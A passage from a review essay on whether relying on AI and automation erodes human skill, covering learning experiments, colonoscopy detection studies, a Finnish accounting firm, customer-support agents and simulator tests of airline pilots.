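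These rates may not fit experienced workers whose work an AI has taken over. In most of the studies, people learned a skill and were tested again later, so the results show how fast recent learners forget. *Competence retention in safety-critical professions* (2020), a review of 40 studies, 39 of them medical, found that novices who never practised after their training lost skill faster than novices who did, and faster than groups with some experience. The baseline is also for complete disuse, whereas people who work with AI usually still do part of the job.

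Even so, the baseline helps us interpret the AI experiments. Most of them last about an hour, which is too short for anyone to forget a skill through disuse. If people do worse afterwards, it is more likely because they missed some practice or tried less hard.

### Learning something new with an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied programmers learning Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once that none of them had used before. The researchers randomly assigned 26 people to work with an AI assistant and 26 to work without one, and let both groups search the web. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, and the assistant could supply complete, correct code for both. Participants then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the researchers had told them to expect it.

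According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, the AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the unaided group 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, a skill people also need to check code written by an AI. Shen and Tamkin think the unaided group learned more because they had more errors to fix. The median programmer ran into three errors without AI and one with it. The AI group did not finish significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. Everyone in the AI group finished, but four people in the unaided group ran out of time.

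Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How people used the assistant | Number of people | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
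| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

Weighted by group size, the 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69 percent, slightly more than the programmers who had no AI. The other 12 averaged about 33 percent. People chose their own way of working, and the more able or more curious ones may have been the ones who asked for explanations, so the gap may not mean that asking protects learning. The highest score comes from only two people. The experiment tested knowledge of one package minutes after the task, and nobody had to write new code without help.

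In an early pilot by Shen and Tamkin, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform and checked the recordings. In online experiments without such checks, cheating would make AI look less harmful than it is, because some of the comparison group would have used it too.

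*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which compared two designs of AI tutor with nearly 1,000 high-school students. The trial ran in about 50 classrooms at a school in Turkey, with four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with a tutor much like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version whose instructions were meant to protect learning, and some with no AI.

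Grades on the practice problems were 48 percent higher with the ordinary tutor and 127 percent higher with the guarded one. On the exam, which students took without the tutors, those who had used the ordinary one scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had AI. The guarded tutor largely avoided this loss, but there is no sign that it raised exam grades nearly as much as practice grades.

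A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have thought that both tutors were working. Students would not have warned the teacher either, because those who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Two later experiments also found that assisted results are a poor guide to unaided ability. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people's scores while using AI overstated how well they later did alone, whereas the scores of people who never asked for AI slightly understated it. In the game studied in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), players with AI help finished with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for players without it. The advantage was no longer reliable in rounds without help, and the players who did best with AI tended to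 do worse on their own.

### Ability or effort

People may do worse on a test after losing AI help because they know less or because they try less hard. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by giving people a button to skip any problem. Adults recruited online worked through fraction problems, and half of them had an AI assistant that already held the answers. They lost the assistant without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, these people solved 57 percent of the last three problems and skipped 20 percent, while people who never had the AI solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

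Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in that first result. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 earlier problems. People with AI could meet this threshold by copying its answers, so the rule removed 26 percent of the unaided group but only 3 percent of the AI group, which left more weak performers in the AI group. The second experiment instead used an unaided test at the start to decide whom to exclude. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6 (71 percent for the AI group against 77), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group again scored lower (76 percent against 89) and skipped more questions (8 percent against 1). AI help therefore lowered later scores, but the second experiment gives a better estimate of the effect on arithmetic than the first.

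The participants had learned fractions years earlier, and 10 to 15 minutes with an assistant cannot have erased that knowledge. Liu and colleagues suggest that working alone feels harder after getting instant answers, and that people who never struggle with a problem do not find out what they can do. Participants earned the same whether or not they answered correctly, so they had little reason to persist, far less than an engineer facing a failed system would have. The experiments also tested people immediately, so they do not show whether the effect lasts until the next day. Liu and colleagues cite some evidence of longer-lasting losses from a 2025 trial by Barcaui, in which undergraduates who had used AI for their coursework still did worse later.

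As with the programmers, results varied with how people used the AI. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, almost the same as the 77 percent solved by the group without an assistant. The 37 people who said they had ignored the assistant solved 89 percent. Neither they nor the group without an assistant used AI, so the 12-point difference between them must come from chance or from the kind of person who ignores an assistant. The initial test of three easy problems had not shown this difference. Similar differences between people could explain part of the gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers.

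A better test is to change how people use AI and measure the effect. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) did this by giving AI users feedback meant to help them judge when to hand work to the AI. These users then scored close to the no-AI group on an unaided test, but not above it. According to the paper, earlier attempts to stop assistants from simply giving answers prevented losses but also produced no gains.

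### When AI help improves later work

Writing is an exception. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) taught 2,238 people five principles of professional writing. One group then practised by rewriting a job application letter with a tool that instantly revised it along those principles, a second group rewrote the letter alone, and a third did not practise. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI. People who had practised with the tool wrote better letters than those who had practised alone, by 0.38 standard deviations, although they had typed only about a quarter as much. A day later, the advantage was 0.41 standard deviations.

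Two further experiments, with about 5,000 people in total, supported this result. In one, people who had practised with AI wrote better letters unaided than those who had looked up examples and tips on Google, and slightly better ones than those who had received personal feedback from professional editors. In the other, people who looked at a letter the AI had revised, without writing anything, improved as much as those who had practised with the tool.

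An AI model scored how closely each letter followed the five principles, which were also built into the tool. Lira and colleagues also asked people which letter would make them more likely to offer an interview, and the improvement was smaller by this measure. These judges slightly favoured letters by people who had practised with AI over letters by people who had practised alone (54 percent against 50). They saw no difference between the AI group and the group with professional editors.

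Lira and colleagues attribute the gain to seeing a good example. A well-revised letter shows what the five principles mean in practice, but the answer to a fraction problem doesn't show how to reach it, so they say their result may not extend to mathematics or programming. The AI also replaced only a few minutes of practice that taught people almost nothing, since a day later those who had practised alone wrote no better than those who had not practised at all. By contrast, the programmers working without AI learned from the errors they had to fix, and Liu and colleagues showed people the correct solution whenever they got a problem wrong. AI help may do most harm when it replaces practice that teaches something, and most good when beginners working alone would have little to learn from. This would explain most of these results, although none of the experiments was designed to test it.

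AI hints can also help people learn mathematics. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 learners to receive hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help with algebra and statistics problems. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help. Learning gains did not differ significantly between the two hint groups, so the trial does not show that ChatGPT taught better than people.

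Research on calculators gives another reason to be cautious about predicting harm. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) cite two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 studies, which found that classroom calculators improved students' skills in operations and problem-solving. Generative AI might differ because it can take over reasoning as well as arithmetic, but Margondai and colleagues call this a hypothesis with only limited evidence so far.

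### From beginners to experts

Most of these experiments concern never-skilling, since the programmers were new to Trio and the students were still learning mathematics. Never-skilling could cause a shortage of people who can take over from a machine, but only after years, as today's beginners replace today's experts. Deskilling could cause a shortage sooner, but testing for it requires participants who were already good at the task.

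A test of skill loss has to study professionals doing work they already know. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a trial in which almost 1,000 consultants at Boston Consulting Group tried data-science tasks, and those with AI did better. Shen and Tamkin add that the extra ability disappeared when the consultants no longer had the AI, which is why the trial's researchers compared it to an "exoskeleton". But data science was not the consultants' field, so they failed to gain a new skill rather than losing one they had. For experts doing their own jobs, the closest evidence comes from endoscopists and call-centre staff whose tools were sometimes unavailable, and from simulator tests of airline pilots.

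The skill-decay figures help explain why experiments on experts are difficult. If experts who stopped doing a task lost accuracy at 0.08 standard deviations a month, they would lose about 0.24 in three months. A trial that compared two groups on a single test would need roughly 270 experts in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a loss that small. Shen and Tamkin had 26 people in each group. Also testing everyone before the trial would reduce the number needed, but an employer would still have to withhold a useful tool from many of its best people for months.

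Studies that last for weeks are less common. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes one in which people judged whether claims were true, a task close to overseeing an AI. Help from AI raised accuracy immediately. Over the weeks, however, people's accuracy before receiving help did not detectably improve, and their accuracy on new claims just after using the AI fell. A trend over time is weaker evidence than a difference between randomly assigned groups, because the claims or people's motivation may also have changed.

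The shorter experiments assigned people to groups at random, which made the groups alike on average in talent, motivation and everything else, so a difference in later scores can be attributed to the AI. Random assignment cannot show that the same difference would appear in other people, after years of use, or in an emergency, and no participant in these trials had to diagnose a failing system under pressure.

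Gan and Gan propose a trial that would come closer, in which an organisation introduces a checking tool to its teams in random order. Some teams would then have used it for a long time, some briefly and some not at all. At intervals, researchers would take the tool away and test everyone on comparable cases. Because the order was random, lower scores among the long-term users would point to the tool rather than to harder cases or a general decline. Some teams, also chosen at random, would receive extra training to replace the practice they had lost. If they kept their skill while the others declined, lost practice would be the likely cause, and the organisation would already have tested a remedy. Every team would eventually get the tool, which might make the trial easier for an employer to accept.

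## Workplaces observed when the tool was unavailable

Employers rarely take a useful tool away from experienced staff just to test them, but researchers have studied three settings where a tool was unavailable for another reason. At four Polish clinics, the tool was switched off on some days as part of a trial, and at a Finnish accounting firm, a manager cancelled it. In both settings, people did worse without the tool than they had before it was introduced. At a customer-support operation where the tool broke down, people did better without it than they had before it was introduced.

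### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while drawing the camera back out, looking mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of an endoscopist's work is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. AI detection software analyses the camera's video and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth.

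In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres that installed AI software in late 2021 as part of a trial. After that, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before installation with those done on AI-off days in the three months after it. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre, while the doctors got used to the tool. All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and they had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

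Before the software was introduced, endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). Afterwards, when working without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but its true size is uncertain. The rate fell at every centre, though by very different amounts.

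| Centre | Detection rate before AI | Detection rate after AI arrived, on AI-off days | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

The two centres with the highest starting rates fell furthest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen if those centres had an unusually good autumn by chance and then returned to normal. Without Centre 3, the overall fall shrinks to 4.5 points and, in a simple comparison, could be due to chance. The fall was also concentrated among the five women on the team, whose combined rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. The 14 men's rate dropped from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, which could be due to chance. Nobody has offered a good reason why AI should affect women's skill more, and the women's high starting rate again suggests that some of the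 fall was a return to normal.

The detection rate for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, showed no sign of falling: the doctors found about 0.06 per colonoscopy in both periods. But these averages are based on only about 50 growths before and 40 after, too few to rule out a rise or fall of nearly half.

### Did the AI cause the fall?

The trial used a calendar to set which days had AI, but it did not assign people to come before or after the installation. The fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent comes from a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to it.

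The later group of patients included more men, who have more adenomas, but was also slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and younger people have fewer. Adjusting for sex and for being over or under 60 barely changed the result. The rate fell by between 6.7 and 8.1 points among women in both age groups and among younger men, so a shift in age and sex cannot explain most of the fall. But more than a third of patients had no recorded reason for their colonoscopy, and the reason also affects how likely a doctor is to find an adenoma. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, considers differences between the patients a major concern, and notes that the study does not make clear how all the later patients came to be examined without AI.

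The best-known objection is that the doctors' workload increased. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. Budzyń and colleagues had reported the increase themselves, explaining that Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres gave the free appointments to patients on the waiting list for diagnosis. Since the study counted only diagnostic examinations, the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than the number of colonoscopies in the study. But the change also adds to the concern that the two groups of patients were not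 comparable, because people who had been waiting may have differed from those seen in the autumn.

In the second period, the same doctors found adenomas in 186 of the 734 patients they examined with AI, or 25.3 percent. That is 2.9 points more than on AI-off days but 3.1 points less than before they had the software, though the drop from the earlier period could be chance. If the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, a helpful tool should have kept the rate at or above its old level. The lower rate may mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas, in which case part of the fall on AI-off days had nothing to do with AI. Or perhaps the doctors searched less carefully on all days once they had the software.

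Budzyń and colleagues favour something like the second explanation, and they argue that randomised trials could therefore have exaggerated AI's benefit. Those trials found that AI raises detection by about 8 points compared with doctors working without it, but the doctors in the comparison group may already have become less careful through using AI on other days. Zhou replies that one would have to check, trial by trial, whether those doctors had used AI at all.

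### Skill or habit

Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose their skill in three months. The doctors also kept practising without AI, which they went without in 47 percent of their examinations in the second period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when deciding alone, which is a change in effort or habit. They cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues that fits this explanation, in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when the AI was on.

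The study had no record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which would have been the most useful evidence on effort. The doctors also knew whether the AI was on. A patient examined on an AI-off day is affected the same way whether the doctor has forgotten how to look or has stopped looking as hard, but a hospital planning for an outage needs to know which has happened. A reminder or a week of unaided work might restore a habit, while lost skill would need retraining.

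One of several letters the journal printed in December 2025, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, shares its main title with the study. In it, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors were redirecting their attention and, with software detecting growths, might concentrate on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. This would be harmless as long as hospitals preserved enough unaided skill for when the AI fails. But if the doctors had used their freed attention well, the examinations with AI should have improved, and the Polish figures show little sign of that.

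In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worried that doctors were learning to wait for the software's boxes. They also asked about sessile serrated lesions, growths that the study's detection rate left out. Budzyń and two of his co-authors agreed in their reply that the loss might be larger for these lesions, which take more mental effort to spot. They described their study as a source of hypotheses and asked for trials to establish whether the effect was real.

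### Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial later tested the question differently. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists before, during and after a period of using AI, over 5,013 colonoscopies. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that does not require laboratory results.

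The six experienced endoscopists found such growths in 28.3 percent of patients before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. For the seven less experienced ones, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent after they lost it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, this final rate was no better than the rate before AI. Six of the 13 doctors had lower rates at the end than at the beginning, five had higher rates and two were unchanged.

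This trial is better evidence than the Polish study in some respects, because researchers planned it in advance and each doctor did many more examinations. It does not rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The last period came about a year and a half after the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill among the less experienced doctors. Three of those doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was no longer available.

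The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were switching between AI and no AI from day to day, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm lasts only while doctors are still using the tool. That would fit a habit, but it could also fit a skill that returns with practice. The experienced Norwegians did an average of 174 colonoscopies each in the final period, so a dip in the first few weeks might not show in the average. They had also gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may have relied on it too little to be harmed by it.

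Okumura and colleagues found a more favourable result at a Japanese hospital where half the examination rooms had AI. They matched more than 4,700 cases over three years. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25 percent improved in examinations without AI, while the others neither improved nor declined. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published with the study, calls this reassuring but notes that the study covers a single hospital and that the software's developers were on the research team. The editorial also wrongly describes the Polish fall as greatest among less experienced endoscopists, although the Polish study included only experienced ones. Three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, and without a group that never used AI, the study cannot show whether they would have improved more without it.

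*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same Japanese data, points out that doctors found more large adenomas without AI, and invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter interprets this as a sign that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. If so, the detection rate is a poor guide to the skill that matters most, because a tiny adenoma counts as much as a large one.

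*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. Evidence on beginners is even scarcer. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials and found that AI improved detection while it was in use. Its priority for future research is how well trainees later work without the tool.

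These findings do not show that patients would be better off without AI. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) describes a large analysis of US health records in which patients examined with AI had close to half the rate of interval cancers (those that appear between one colonoscopy and the next) seen in earlier practice. Like the Polish study, the analysis compares AI with earlier practice, so it has some of the same weaknesses. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

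### The accounting firm

The Finnish firm whose accountants struggled with depreciation after losing their program provides more dramatic but much less precise evidence of lost skill. For *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, the researchers returned several times, until 2020, and recorded 25 interviews with 16 people, including managers and the program's supplier. This paper reports that the firm had used the program for seven years, but the 2018 paper reports more than a decade.

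The task was hard because Finnish companies may depreciate an asset by one amount in their accounts and another in their tax return. Someone has to track the difference every year, or it builds up until the books no longer match, and by then it is difficult to trace. The official guidance gives little practical help, so accountants learn mainly by handling cases. The program did the tracking, filled in the tax forms and incorporated changes in the law.

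*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* explains the decline as a loop. People can make a burdensome task easier slowly, by doing it attentively until they are good at it, or immediately, by handing it to software. When the software works, they stop worrying and pay less attention. Their skill fades, the task becomes harder to do by hand, and the software becomes even more attractive. In a second loop, managers see no reason to insist on training because the software raises output, and the staff pay even less attention.

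The accountants stopped following what the program did, although it had a function that explained its steps. They also stopped keeping up with tax law, and one recalled tuning out during training sessions because the software would handle the changes. Finally, they stopped checking the results. When the tax office queried a report, another accountant pasted in the answer the program had prepared.

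### Why nobody noticed

The program made so few errors that the tax office, which had once contacted the accountants routinely, rarely needed to. One accountant with 15 years at the firm insisted that there had been "no danger" because the program worked. Even the explanation function may have made matters worse by reassuring people that they could look things up if they needed to.

Managers had also tried to preserve the firm's expertise by appointing one accountant as the program's "key user", who attended outside courses and passed the knowledge on to colleagues. Outside training was optional for everyone else, and nobody tested what they knew. This left the firm dependent on the key user, who disliked the decision to drop the program and left soon afterwards.

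Unlike the organisation in Gan and Gan's model, the firm's managers did not know that skill was fading. The head of the unit, herself highly proficient, was surprised when an accountant could explain a figure only by saying it came from the program's report. Better information might have changed her decisions.

This ignorance affected the firm's choice of a new system. One accountant told Rinta-Kahila and colleagues that people had decided to leave out a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the function that recorded the differences between accounts and tax.

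The accountants had a motive to stress their difficulties in the interviews, since they resented losing the program and wanted its features back. Some of their trouble would have occurred anyway, because even a fully skilled accountant would have found the work slower in a spreadsheet. The missing entries are stronger evidence, because clients and the tax office noticed the mismatches themselves. The evidence for the loop is weaker. The researchers built it from the same interviews it is meant to explain, then asked professional accountants whether it seemed relevant and useful. They said it did, which makes the loop plausible, but the study had no comparison with a firm that had used the program and kept its skills.

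### How the firm recovered

The accountants taught themselves from the program's manual, the regulations and colleagues in other departments. They could still open old client records in the program, so they copied its forms into spreadsheets and worked backwards to find out how it had calculated its figures. The firm ran workshops on sample cases, sent staff on courses and this time made attendance compulsory. The team also wrote manuals so that the next person would not have to learn the work from scratch.

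By the middle of 2017, about two years after the switch, the researchers judged that the accountants' skills were clearly improving. But the accountants had to do a lot of tedious work, and one who had handled depreciation as a sideline now spent most of her time on it. The firm was also lucky that the old program still opened, its supplier was willing to sell advice, and the head of the unit understood the subject. An organisation whose AI provider had shut down might have none of these advantages.

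The firm tried to automate the repetitive parts again in the new system rather than decide to do the work by hand, and it expected the whole team, not just the team leader, to know how the task worked. In *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024), the accounting manager still considers the old program highly beneficial and blames complacency for what happened. He may be right, since years of almost error-free reports could easily outweigh two difficult years.

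### Support agents who kept what they had learned

The main contrary case comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by online chat for a software company. The company gave them an AI assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could send, edit or ignore. On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour, and the gains went mostly to newer and less skilled agents. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

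When the assistant occasionally broke down, agents still handled chats faster than they had before they ever used it. If they had merely been passing on its answers, their speed should have returned to its old level or fallen below it. The gain was larger among agents who had used the assistant for longer and among those who had followed its suggestions more closely. The agents who relied on it most seem to have learned most, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that relying on AI always weakens people's skills.

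Speed during an outage is an incomplete measure of agents' skill because a quick answer can still be a bad one. Agents also serve ordinary customers for only a limited time during an outage, and they can reuse replies they remember the assistant suggesting the week before. Working without the assistant for months, or supporting a new product it had never covered, would be a harder test.

These agents might differ from the Polish doctors and the Finnish accountants for several plausible reasons. Many were new and had little skill to lose. The assistant had learned from past conversations, including those of the company's best agents, so beginners constantly saw good examples. Lira and colleagues found in their letter-writing experiments that people can learn from examples in much the same way. The agents also stayed involved because they had to read each suggestion and decide whether it suited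 the customer, whereas the accounting program produced a finished tax form that its users didn't need to understand.

The average also obscures the result for the best agents, who gained least from the assistant. These are the people a company that depends on a few experts would turn to in a long outage. The study is good evidence that AI can bring beginners up to a useful standard, which would increase the number of people able to help, but it is much weaker evidence that AI preserves the skill of the best agents.

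### What clinicians fear

Surveys find widespread worry about skill loss. In one from 2026, 70 percent of nurses and 77 percent of physicians feared it. Specialists have also begun to survey their own fields. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, for example, covers how lung specialists perceive the risk.

Such numbers measure what people believe about their skills, and the accounting firm shows how wrong those beliefs can be. A survey there in 2014 would probably have found almost no concern, even though the accountants could no longer do the work themselves. One of them, asked later whether she had worried while the program was running, said "no worries whatsoever". People can just as easily fear a loss that has not happened, as a doctor may after reading about the Polish study. The Norwegian trial found no clear loss.

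Survey results also depend on who answers. For *Endoscopist and Patients' Values and Preferences on Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopy*, the World Endoscopy Organization asked endoscopists how much they agreed with a list of statements, and reached them through its newsletter and its committee members' personal emails. People with strong views about AI are more likely to reply to such an invitation. Surveys can still help find out whether staff would accept a remedy such as regular days without AI, because worried doctors have more reason to cooperate than complacent ones.

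### Comparing the three cases

In all three workplaces, results with the tool did not show how people would perform without it. The accountants produced nearly perfect reports but depended on the tool almost completely. The support agents' results also improved, but unlike the accountants, they had learned something. In Poland, a manager who compared detection rates on days with and without AI would have seen a 2.9-point gain with AI, but would have missed that both rates were lower than before the tool arrived. Only an earlier record could reveal that decline. The clinics had one because detection rates are a routine measure in colonoscopy, but the accounting firm had no similar record.

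The cases conflict on what long use of a tool does to people, and there are two possible explanations. One is experience, since the veterans in Poland did worse and the beginners in customer support did better. The other is what the tool shows its user. A suggested reply shows an agent how to answer the next customer, while a box on a screen shows a doctor where a growth is but not how to search for one. The two explanations are hard to separate with only three cases, each from a different job. The less experienced Norwegian doctors provide some evidence, because they were relative beginners using a tool that draws boxes. They improved while it was on but kept no clear benefit afterwards, which suggests that being a beginner is not enough for a lasting benefit and that the tool also has to show people something they can reuse. This evidence is weak because there were only seven doctors, some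 of whom did very few examinations at the end.

The accountants had also gone without practice for far longer than the others. They had used their program for at least seven years, with no days off from it, while the Polish doctors had used theirs for about three months and still did nearly half their work without it. The doctors and the support agents could expect their tools back, so neither group had to relearn anything. The accountants' program was gone for good, and theirs is the only one of the three cases that shows how people rebuild a skill after losing it.

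## Manual flying skill in automated airliners

Airline pilots have worked with capable automation for decades, and researchers can safely take it away in a simulator. Pilots are therefore the best-tested group of experienced professionals doing their own job without their usual tools. Most can still handle the controls, although those who rarely fly by hand are less precise. Pilots have more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft is and what should happen next.

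### What the automation does and what the crew does

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) divides cockpit automation by the human skill it replaces. Some systems replace hand-eye work. The *flight director* calculates and displays the control movements that will keep the aircraft on course, while the *autopilot* and *autothrottle* move the flight controls and adjust the engines. Other systems replace thinking. The crew enter the whole route into the *flight management computer* before departure. The computer then tracks the aircraft's position, detects when it reaches each point on the route and directs it to the next one. An alerting system monitors the instruments and engines, identifies failures and often recommends what to do.

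The crew still program these systems and are supposed to check them as they work. For example, when the computer calculates where the descent should begin, the pilots should make a rough calculation too. They also have to fly the aircraft by hand if the automation fails or disconnects. Airlines have very different policies on manual flying at other times, according to *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA. Some require full automation except at take-off and landing, and others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever they can below a certain height.

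Researchers had reason to expect hand-eye skills and thinking skills to fade at different speeds. In a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, people learned to fly on instruments and then stopped for four months. They kept most of their hand-eye skill if they had learned it well, but their recall of procedures and ability to picture the aircraft's position deteriorated. Working airline pilots, by contrast, see the automation do these tasks on every flight, and following its work closely might be enough to keep them in practice.

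### Hands and minds

Casner and colleagues tested this with 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Each spent about five hours in a full simulator, flying into an airport that most did not know. The co-pilot, who was working with the researchers, carried out instructions but offered no advice. The researchers counted a speed error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed, and an altitude error when a pilot strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude.

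| Share of assignments with an error | Full automation | By hand, with flight director and autothrottle | By hand, without flight director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, during arrival | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Altitude, during arrival | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Speed, after abandoning a landing | Not tested | 38% | 6% |

Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, yet the group made few serious errors when flying that way. The differences during arrival could be due to chance. After an abandoned landing, when the crew must do a lot in a short time, pilots held their speed much better without the flight director and autothrottle than with them. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots may not fully understand the autothrottle when they use it without the autopilot. A partly automated cockpit can therefore be harder to manage than one with no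 automation, and practising with some systems on may not prepare a pilot to fly without them.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacon, without the flight management computer. They had all learned to do this but no longer practised it. Nearly all could tune the beacon and fly to it, so they had not forgotten how the equipment worked. But four failed to begin a descent they had just read aloud from the chart, six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. Only one of the 16 made no errors. Casner told Inside Science that keeping a picture of the flight in one's head is "flat-out intellectual work".

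The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the alerts that normally identify the fault. When one altimeter went wrong, every pilot remarked on it, but five did not check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. In the hardest test, every airspeed reading in the cockpit was false. Fifteen pilots followed the readings until the stall warning went off, meaning the wings were close to losing lift. Fourteen correctly lowered the nose, but only five added power. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Pilots who said their airline's training covered puzzling instrument readings did no better.

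Casner and colleagues suggested that mind-wandering might explain the differences between pilots. They asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots were thinking about something else 20 percent of the time when they had the flight management computer and 5 percent when they did not. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. They may have stopped following what the automation was doing and lost the skill as a result. With only 16 pilots, however, the true correlation could be from about 0.1 to 0.8, and people who daydream may be worse at navigation for other reasons.

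The experiment also has no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group of pilots who had never used the automation. It shows that experienced pilots did one kind of task well and another badly, but its only evidence of their earlier ability is their own accounts of their training. Those accounts are fairly convincing for navigation, since pilots once had to use radio beacons routinely. Nobody knows whether the same pilots would have handled instrument failures better 20 years earlier.

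### Does recent practice matter more than experience?

If skill fades without use, pilots who have recently flown by hand should outperform those who have not, even those with more total experience. In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009; main results published with colleagues in 2010) tested 66 pilots from one airline in a Boeing 737 simulator. The pilots approached a runway in cloud and a crosswind, with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. They could not see the runway at the height where they had to decide whether to land, so they had to climb away on one engine.

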